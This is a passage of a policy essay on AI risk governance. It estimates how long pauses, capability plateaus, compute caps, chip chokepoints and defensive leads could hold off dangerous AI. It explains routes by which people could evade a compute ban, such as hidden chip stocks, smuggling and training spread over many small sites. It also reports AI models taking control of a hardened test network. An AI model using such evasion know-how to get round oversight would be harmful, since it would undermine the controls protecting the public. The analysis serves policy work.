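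During a slowdown, AI capabilities still advance towards the level at which a mistake becomes irreversible. Spreading one year of progress over ten gives researchers ten times as long to notice a warning, but they still have to stop if one comes. Developers could also pause after each increase in capability, as they would under a ban that governments lifted in stages. If each pause lasted three years and there were ten such steps to superintelligence, reaching it would take at least thirty years.

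## How long a plateau in AI capabilities could last

Every pause discussed so far depends on people choosing to start and maintain it. A plateau needs no treaty or inspectors, because nobody knows how to build anything more dangerous. But nobody can extend a plateau either, so if one ended while safety researchers still needed ten more years, governments would have to hold AI back by other means.

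How long a plateau lasts depends on what stopped progress. Developers may be missing an idea, they may have run out of a resource such as electricity or money, or they may have reached a permanent limit set by nature.

### Ceilings, missing ideas and true limits

Developers have improved AI largely by using more chips, power, text and money, none of which can grow quickly forever. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost multiplies by 2.5 each year, it would reach about $98 billion after five years and $9.5 trillion after ten. The ten-year figure is roughly 8% of current annual world output, so growth in spending would have to slow before then.

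A shortage of power or chips would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. Power companies would still build power stations, chip makers would still improve their chips, and an economy growing by 3% a year can afford twice as much after about 23 years. The shortage would therefore last for years or perhaps a couple of decades.

A shortage of text is different because people can't write much faster than they do now. Cappelen and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models learn badly from text written by other models. If so, the shortage would be a case of a missing idea, and would last until somebody found a better way to learn from limited data.

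Toby Ord has raised a related concern about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, so each improvement takes a great deal of computing. If recent progress depends on multiplying that computing, progress should slow when budgets stop growing at that pace.

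Other sceptics think more computing will not be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a model of the physical world that they could use to plan. Cappelen and colleagues name Gary Marcus as a prominent defender of the view that planning cannot come from scale alone. On these views, progress will stall until someone invents a different kind of system.

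The case for a true limit is more philosophical. Cappelen and colleagues describe an argument that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence is not a single quantity. On this view, learning, reasoning and creativity are separate abilities, and a machine could exceed people at many tasks without being more intelligent overall. Cappelen and colleagues answer with Bostrom's example of a being that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster, which would be extremely powerful whether or not its intelligence could be scored.

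Human-level AI might already be dangerous, so a limit on AI capabilities would protect people only if it were below human level. But brains show that matter can support human-level thought. It is hard to see what law of nature would keep machines from reaching that level, unless thought depends on something only living tissue can do.

### The wait for a missing idea

The arithmetic of small yearly risks also gives a sense of how long the wait for an idea might be. If a is the yearly chance that somebody finds it, the chance that the plateau outlasts T years is

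(1 − a)^T

If a plateau has a 2% chance of ending each year, its median length is 35 years, and about 13% of plateaus last more than a century. The table shows how much these figures change with the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of finding the idea | Median wait | Outlasts 10 years | Outlasts 30 years | Outlasts 100 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7 years | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 years | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
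| 2% | 35 years | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A plateau would have an even chance of lasting 3,000 years only if its chance of ending in any given year were below about 1 in 4,300. Cappelen and colleagues are therefore right that objections to scaling matter more for decades than for millennia. Even if LeCun is right about language models, a plateau would still end when someone built the kind of system he recommends.

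The length of a plateau also depends on how many ideas are missing. If progress needs two ideas, one after the other, and each has a 2% yearly chance of being found, the median wait rises to 84 years and about 40% of plateaus last more than a century. If either of two ideas would be enough, the median falls to 18 years. Someone who expects a long plateau therefore has to believe that several ideas are missing, or that the one missing idea is very hard to find.

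The yearly chance that a plateau ends also depends on how many people are looking for a way past it. A stall might drive investors away and slow the search. But if a plateau began now, researchers would have AI systems that already do some research, which nobody had during earlier stalls. Cappelen and colleagues argue that once AI reaches roughly human level, each improvement could speed up the next. Systems somewhat below that level might still help find the missing advance.

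A plateau of this kind could end abruptly. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years during a ten-year plateau, whoever found the idea could apply it with 32 times the computing power available when the plateau began. This is the overhang described earlier, and it can happen without a ban. The jump would be smaller if investors had stopped buying chips, but companies might keep buying them to run existing AI systems that earn money.

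### The AI winters

AI research has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. Historians usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for a British research council in 1973, and the British and US governments cut their AI funding. Funding recovered with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Japan's government began a large computing project in 1982, and Western governments responded with projects of their own.

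The second winter began around 1987. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed when desktop machines matched their performance, and companies found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed outside the cases their rules covered. The winter is usually said to have ended around 1993, as researchers turned to statistical methods that learned from data. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, stayed out of favour for longer. Researchers had popularised the standard method of training neural networks in 1986, but the networks' big success came in 2012, when one trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

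A method can also exist for decades before computers are powerful enough to make it work well, as happened from 1986 to 2012. Researchers had the central method throughout those 26 years and improved it in the meantime. The main things they lacked were computing power and large datasets. Once they had both, progress was fast.

By the usual dates, the two AI winters lasted about twelve years in total, which suggests that a winter has roughly a one in six chance of ending in any given year. If the second winter lasted until 2012, that chance is about 6%, and the median wait for a winter to end is 11 years. Two cases are very weak evidence, and both were slumps in funding and reputation more than halts in capability. Cappelen and colleagues note that science needs investment, talent and suitable norms, so technical and social barriers are hard to separate. Still, neither winter gives much reason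 to expect a plateau lasting centuries.

### Signs of a plateau in 2026

The main measures of AI progress showed no plateau in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

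Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is an increase of about 15 points a year since GPT-5. OpenAI says its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). This is the company's own claim, but such a gain does not look like a plateau.

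A short stall would be weak evidence of a lasting plateau. GPT-4 scored about 126.2 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and the first model to beat it came almost a year later and scored 126.5. Observers in early 2024 could reasonably have suspected a plateau. But Epoch found that progress nearly doubled in speed, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The scores for early 2023 are uncertain by several points, so the stall may have been less complete than it looks.

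The cause of recent progress matters more for the future than its speed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of comments, observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so both may have benefited from the same idea, large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, progress could slow once they have made most of the gains that idea offers.

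METR, which evaluates AI systems, reached a different view of Anthropic. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimates that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and thinks AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The gains from a one-off idea may run out and spending will reach a limit, but research that AI speeds up could help developers get past both limits.

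Naam argues that tests exaggerate what AI can do. METR's best-known chart measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. By that measure, the longest tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Naam finds that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. An estimate based on Epoch's index is 33 times too high for OpenAI.

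A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, AI would close the gap in less than two years, and if it doubled once a year, in about five years. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the trend, but even growth at that slower rate wouldn't be a plateau.

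OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks, but they are improving. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

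The best evidence that current methods are missing an idea may be how badly AI learns on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. People improve at a job by doing it. If current methods cannot give AI this ability, its scores on short tests could keep rising while it remained a poor substitute for an experienced worker.

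### When a plateau of decades would be enough

A plateau in AI capabilities can prevent a catastrophe only if it begins before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause one. If the record score on Epoch's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise 42 points in three years, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A plateau that began after another jump of that size might come too late, so predicting that progress will stop someday is not enough to show that a plateau will prevent a catastrophe.

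If the plateau begins in time, the chance of reaching a secure state before it ends depends on how long the work takes. This can be calculated like the race between exit and collapse, with the yearly chance of finding the missing idea replacing the collapse rate. If that chance is 2% and the background risk is still 0.2% a year, the world reaches a secure state first 94% of the time when the work takes three years on average, 60% when it takes thirty, and 13% when it takes three hundred. So a plateau of decades would probably be long enough if the shorter estimates of the work are right, but not if the longest are.

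These figures assume that people use the plateau to prepare. Cappelen and colleagues write that humanity would need to do very little to avoid destruction during a technical plateau, and that safety research should then focus on less dramatic risks, such as misinformation. That advice is reasonable if the plateau is permanent but bad if it is temporary, because people would need those decades to prepare. People living through a plateau couldn't easily tell which kind it was. After twenty years without progress, many would probably conclude that the danger had never been real, and funding for safety research might fall sharply, as funding for AI did in the AI winters.

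If the idea that ended the plateau led to a very different kind of AI, decades of alignment research on language models might not apply to it. Better vaccines, more secure software and controls on who can command powerful systems would be more likely to remain useful, because they depend less on how the AI works.

Governments could also use the time to agree on a ban that would take over as the protection when the plateau ended. Companies and countries would give up little by signing, since nobody could build the forbidden systems anyway, and inspectors would have years to practise. Cappelen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which humanity bans research without knowing that it would have failed. It would be hard to persuade governments to pay for inspections while the danger seemed remote. The ban would first be seriously tested when somebody found the idea needed to build the forbidden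 systems and had the most to gain by ignoring the ban.

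## How better algorithms and more chips weaken limits on compute

A ban that took over from a plateau would probably limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to track ideas. Such a limit weakens over time because, as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data, they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A training run of a size that is harmless today could therefore produce a dangerous system in a few years without exceeding the limit.

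Suppose an ability takes C₀ operations to reach today, and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year. After t years, the same ability takes

C(t) = C₀/a^t

The MIRI draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves runs below 10²² unmonitored. Once algorithms are more than a hundred times as efficient, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will fall below the lower threshold. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, reaching that point takes ln 100/ln a years, or about 4.2 years if efficiency triples annually.

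Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ operations because they expect models trained with less to be safe, given 2025 algorithms. The last column of the table therefore uses a hypothetical dangerous run that needs 10²⁷ operations today, about 250 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. It shows when that run would fit on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that the draft allows anyone to keep outside a monitored facility. At half their top speed, these chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year.

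| Yearly growth in efficiency | Today's 10²⁴ run fits under 10²² | Today's 10²⁷ run fits on 16 H100s for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

Running anything above 10²² operations on those 16 chips without approval would break the agreement, but inspectors could not easily detect it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using a less precise form of arithmetic that doubles their speed, would pass 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

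Officials could lower the limits as efficiency grew. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could do so at once for thirty days, or longer if the Executive Council approved. But to keep up with a threefold yearly gain, officials would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually the limit would reach ordinary computers. After about twelve years, a home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could do the equivalent of the 10²⁷ run in a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

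### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates how much larger models and their training data would have had to be to match the improvement from each year's algorithmic progress. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

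The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. On this scale, a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the sixfold estimate ranges from 2× to 50× across families of models, and that other methods in the same paper gave 10× and 20×.

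The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of ability, it measures how fast the least compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is 16× a year, and an average weighted by judgement is about 60×. The post's overall guess for the following year is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

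The individual results vary widely: the compute needed fell about twofold each year for one level of ability and about 30,000-fold for another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this as evidence that the method is unreliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models were inflating the average. Without those models, the average yearly reduction fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point about them. The critic still expected the compute needed for one level of ability to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

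Such figures measure catch-up, the speed at which later developers can reproduce an existing ability. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. They can also use a strong model to produce training material for a weaker one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the compute.

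Part of the measured gain may also not be real. Later developers may have trained their models to do well on the tests, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to use. On the other hand, the older threefold estimate leaves out every improvement made after pre-training, so it probably understates how fast later developers can catch up.

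The best rate to use for a ban depends on when the ban begins. If a company has already built a dangerous system and others can learn from its outputs, the high catch-up rates apply. If nobody has built one, there are no such outputs to learn from, and the frontier rate matters more. This is a strong reason to start a ban before dangerous systems exist, but the frontier rate is still hard to estimate. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of 10× a year for training as a whole, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

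### Sudden jumps and cheap methods

The formula describes smooth progress, but some advances arrive all at once. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Other estimates are much higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about 77× for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. At the threefold rate, that is nearly four years of progress from a single idea, almost enough to use up the margin between the draft's two thresholds.

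Gradual progress would give officials time to lower the limits on compute, but a sudden advance might not. Researchers who made one in secret would have no reason to report it, and those who made one by accident might publish it before anyone recognised the danger.

Some ways of improving a model need little compute. The MIRI draft would let people train existing models further, using up to 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and anyone can download many of them. For a person who starts with one of these models, most of the computation has already been done. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques applied after pre-training usually improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the pre-training compute would, and that early reasoning methods were equivalent to about ten times the pre-training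 compute on some tests.

Specialised models can need even less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, a hundredth of the amount the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. They warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. Even on the day it took effect, a compute limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence would therefore leave part of the misuse route open, so it would not be a complete common-mode defeater.

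### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. Through the access effect, more people can afford a given level of AI ability. Through the performance effect, everyone gets more ability for the same money.

Their example has three developers: a large company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with some new ability, called Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has used the same improvements to move far beyond Capability X.

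Suppose, for illustration, that the large company spends $1 billion on a training run, the firm $10 million and the individual $100,000. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, so each dollar goes about 4.2 times as far every year. The firm can afford Capability X about three years after the large company, and the individual about six years after. By the time the individual can afford it, the large company's $1 billion goes ten thousand times as far as it did at the start.

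Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else, then relax these assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending quickly and keep their best methods secret, which delays others. When a company publishes a trained model, people with small budgets get its abilities sooner, without paying for the training.

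Developers who obey a compute cap can't use greater efficiency to pull ahead with ever larger runs, while each ability still gets cheaper every year for people who evade the cap. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar when a technology reaches a natural limit, where the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. Law-abiding developers may therefore lose the advantage that could have helped them defend against others. They may also lose the chance to see a danger first. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, so an illegal run might be the first to show everything a new and more efficient method can do.

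### Whether progress would continue under a cap

These projections all assume that efficiency would keep growing after governments capped compute. But developers achieved the past gains while their budgets grew about fourfold a year, and some of those gains may have depended on the growing budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with small models. They took a modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference, a tiny part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

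Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. They extended this trend to the compute of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

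If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few old inventions that became more valuable as developers trained larger models. A cap on training compute would stop that growth in value. At the very small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate that algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade, or about 1.35× a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take more than fifteen years instead of 4.2.

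A cap might also make new methods harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that works only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute could discard it. Small experiments can also make ideas look too promising. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic advances would never have happened if compute had not become cheaper, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error they required.

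The evidence for this hopeful view is limited. Gundlach and colleagues used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations per run and extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. They tested no changes to the training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI's post calls their argument plausible but the extrapolation heroic.

It also suggests that some progress comes from better data. Developers now filter their training text carefully, use models to write more of it, and spend billions of dollars on data. AI abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, so better data explains the improvement more easily than larger training runs do. Gains from better data might continue under a cap on compute, particularly if people could use existing models to write new training data.

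In 2017, researchers developed the transformer using runs of very roughly 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of what the MIRI draft would allow without monitoring. An equally important idea could therefore come from experiments that nobody had to report. A cap would probably slow progress to less than 3× a year, since it would remove the gains that come from scale, but a cap as high as 10²⁴ would still allow enough experiments for progress to continue.

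### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap needs limits on research as well. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training over many places, or otherwise to evade the thresholds
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would divide this work into research allowed under supervision and research banned outright. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing that research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

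If limits on compute cut yearly growth in efficiency from 3× to 1.5×, a hundredfold gain would take 11 years instead of 4, and at 1.2× it would take 25. For the gap between MIRI's two thresholds to last 30 years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 17% a year.

To enforce the limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, put auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. This is easiest with the most important people, because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban would probably work well against large companies, which need many staff and can't easily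 hide them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would work less well against a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers.

The line between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw. A technique for training a medical model on fewer patient records might also train a general model on less text. Safety research raises the same problem, because understanding what happens inside a model may help researchers make it more capable. Loose rules would let dangerous work continue under other names, but strict rules could stop research that might eventually let the world lift the ban.

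Methods are also harder to remove from circulation than chips. Inspectors who find a hidden data centre can switch it off, but once a method is on the internet, every future violator can use it, so a single failure of the research ban permanently weakens the compute cap. Some of these methods may already exist, since the leading companies have stopped publishing their best work. If a halt scattered their staff, years of unpublished improvements would go with them, and efficiency outside the companies could keep rising even if nobody discovered anything new.

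AI systems that do research are another difficulty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so they focused on stopping the training of new ones. They warn that inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a running model is working on than whether someone is training one. Someone could use agents like those in Chen and colleagues' safety research to find ways for training to use less compute. If a ban left such models running, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked them to do as well as monitoring the researchers.

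Research limits could be worth having even if some people evade them. They would end most of the funding, open publication and large experiments behind past progress, and most researchers want to obey the law. But nobody has ever tried to restrict a whole field of software research worldwide, so any estimate of how much the limits would slow progress is a guess.

### Chips outside control

Better hardware weakens a compute limit by letting more people afford the operations that a dangerous system needs, though it doesn't reduce the number needed. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If the trend continued from 2025, the price of computing power equal to sixteen H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $16,000 in ten years, which many small businesses could afford.

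Cheaper chips and better algorithms can together greatly reduce the cost of training. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The research limits would slow the improvement of chips, but factories could still make existing designs more cheaply as they gained experience.

Chips that already exist are a more immediate problem. The draft gives countries 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think this is easy for large data centres, which use a lot of land and power, but gets harder as data centres get smaller. The table shows their judgements and how much computation each group of chips could do in a year at half its top speed.

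| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find | Operations in a year |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100,000 | Easy | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Under 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

A hidden group of 100 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about eight months. A group of 1,000, which inspectors might not find, could perform four times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in a year. The most advanced models use far more compute, so this doesn't make such groups dangerous today, but greater efficiency would make them more dangerous every year.

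Smuggling even a very small share of chips can produce hidden stocks of this size. Losing 0.1% of every million chips would be enough for a group of 1,000. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre, but a government that wanted to hide some of its chips could undermine the count in its own country. They therefore add surprise inspections and independent checks by the United States and China.

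The hidden chips would not last forever, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, only a third would be left after five years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that third could do 80 times as much work as the full stock could with the original algorithms, but only one and a half times as much if they improved 1.35-fold a year.

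People could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and could in theory perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Chips in different places exchange information slowly, so the real figure would be lower, but even a tenth of the theoretical figure would exceed the ban's limit. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips that work together as one group, limiting the memory of each unmonitored group, and banning research into training over many sites. The first rule is the weakest because inspectors could enforce it only after discovering that the separate owners were cooperating.

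Better chips could eventually make some of this easier to control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features that let inspectors monitor chips remotely even if a government tried to interfere. Until then, inspectors have to know where the chips are.

### How long the chip chokepoint could last

The supply of AI chips still depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

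How long this lasts depends most of all on whether China can build its own chip supply chain. In 2025 Scher and colleagues described China's chip industry as emerging, with some notable AI chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made fairly advanced processors with older lithography machines, though this takes more steps and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for the first chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. After making a first working chip, factories also need years to reach reliable large-scale production.

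But China might not need to match TSMC. A hundred thousand chips, each half as fast as an H100, could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If dangerous AI needs 10²⁷ operations today, about three months of efficiency gains at the threefold yearly rate would lower the requirement to what those chips can perform in a year. Older chips use more electricity, but a government that considered the project vital could pay for it.

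For smaller countries and private groups, the life of the chokepoint depends on how many chips they can get and how fast efficiency grows. Suppose that dangerous AI needs D operations today and that a group's uncontrolled chips can perform U operations in a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and the group's stock of chips grows by a factor of g, the chokepoint fails after

t = ln(D/U)/ln(a × g) years

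The table again takes D to be 10²⁷, and gives the group 1,000 H100s at the start.

| Reading | Yearly growth in efficiency | Uncontrolled chips | Time until the chokepoint fails |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Pessimistic | 16× | Double every year | 1.2 years |
| Middle | 3× | Stay the same | 3.8 years |
| Optimistic | 1.35× | Stay the same | 14 years |

The starting figures are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. If dangerous AI needed ten times as much compute, the limits would last about eight months longer in the pessimistic case, two years longer in the middle case and nearly eight years longer in the optimistic case. If it needed only 10²⁵ operations, 1,000 chips would already be enough.

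A chokepoint held by the United States and its allies might constrain China into the 2030s on an optimistic reading, provided that dangerous AI needs enormous numbers of the best chips. On a pessimistic reading, it has already failed because Chinese factories can make enough weaker chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had dismantled its existing chips and chip factories, but China already has both.

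A chokepoint therefore works much better with China's cooperation than without it. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could monitor its chip factories along with everyone else's, and the main task would be to keep chips away from smaller countries and private groups. Even then, the optimistic estimate of fourteen years is only about half of the thirty years that research towards a secure state might take. It also depends on both tight control of hardware and very slow progress in algorithms.

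## How long a lead of defence over attack can be kept

If dangerous AI spreads in spite of limits on compute, people can still protect themselves as long as defenders get each new capability early enough to prepare. Defenders have to find the weaknesses that the capability exposes, build a protection and install it everywhere people need it. Their lead is long enough when

L > F + B + D

where L is the defensive lead, F is the time defenders take to find the weaknesses, B is the time to build the protection and D is the time to deploy it. Take a lead of six months. If finding and building take a month each and deployment takes three, defenders finish with a month to spare. If deployment takes eight months, attackers have four months in which to strike, however quickly the research went.

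Attackers also need time to turn a capability into an attack, which adds to the defenders' lead. This usually takes much longer in biology than in software. A criminal with a model that finds software flaws might break into a computer the same day, but a group with the design for a virus would still need a laboratory, materials and practice.

### A new race for each capability

Defences that stop one generation of AI may not stop the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in, as Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take control of it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months later, did the same for $168. Real companies might do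 better, because the test network had no security staff to respond to an attack and a faulty router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

Suppose each new dangerous capability carries a 2% chance that defences come too late and a catastrophe follows. The chance of getting through fifty capabilities is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At two capabilities a year, fifty would arrive in 25 years, which is less than the thirty years that work towards a secure state might take. The result depends heavily on whether failures become rarer over time, as it does for the dangerous periods that Cappelen and colleagues predict under Equilibrium Fluctuation.

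| Change in the chance of failure with each new capability | Chance of getting through 50 |
|---|---:|
| Rises by 5% | 1% |
| Stays at 2% | 36% |
| Falls by 5% | 69% |
| Falls by 10% | 82% |

Defenders also need a margin, because a lead that is long enough on average will sometimes be too short. Suppose defenders have an average lead of six months and need an average of four, but the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. If the variation follows a bell curve, defences will be late about 9% of the time, and the chance that they are ready in time in fifty cases in a row is less than 1%. Most of the failures would probably not end in catastrophe. To be late only 2% of the time, defenders would need an average lead of about seven months.

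### How far behind attackers are

Nobody has measured the defensive lead directly. The closest substitute is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The lag for cyberattacks may be slightly longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that each tested a particular skill, the best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai,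 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it only matched one nearly seven months older.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that open models lag by 5.7 months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AI's offensive cyber ability has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so attackers with open models are roughly one doubling behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

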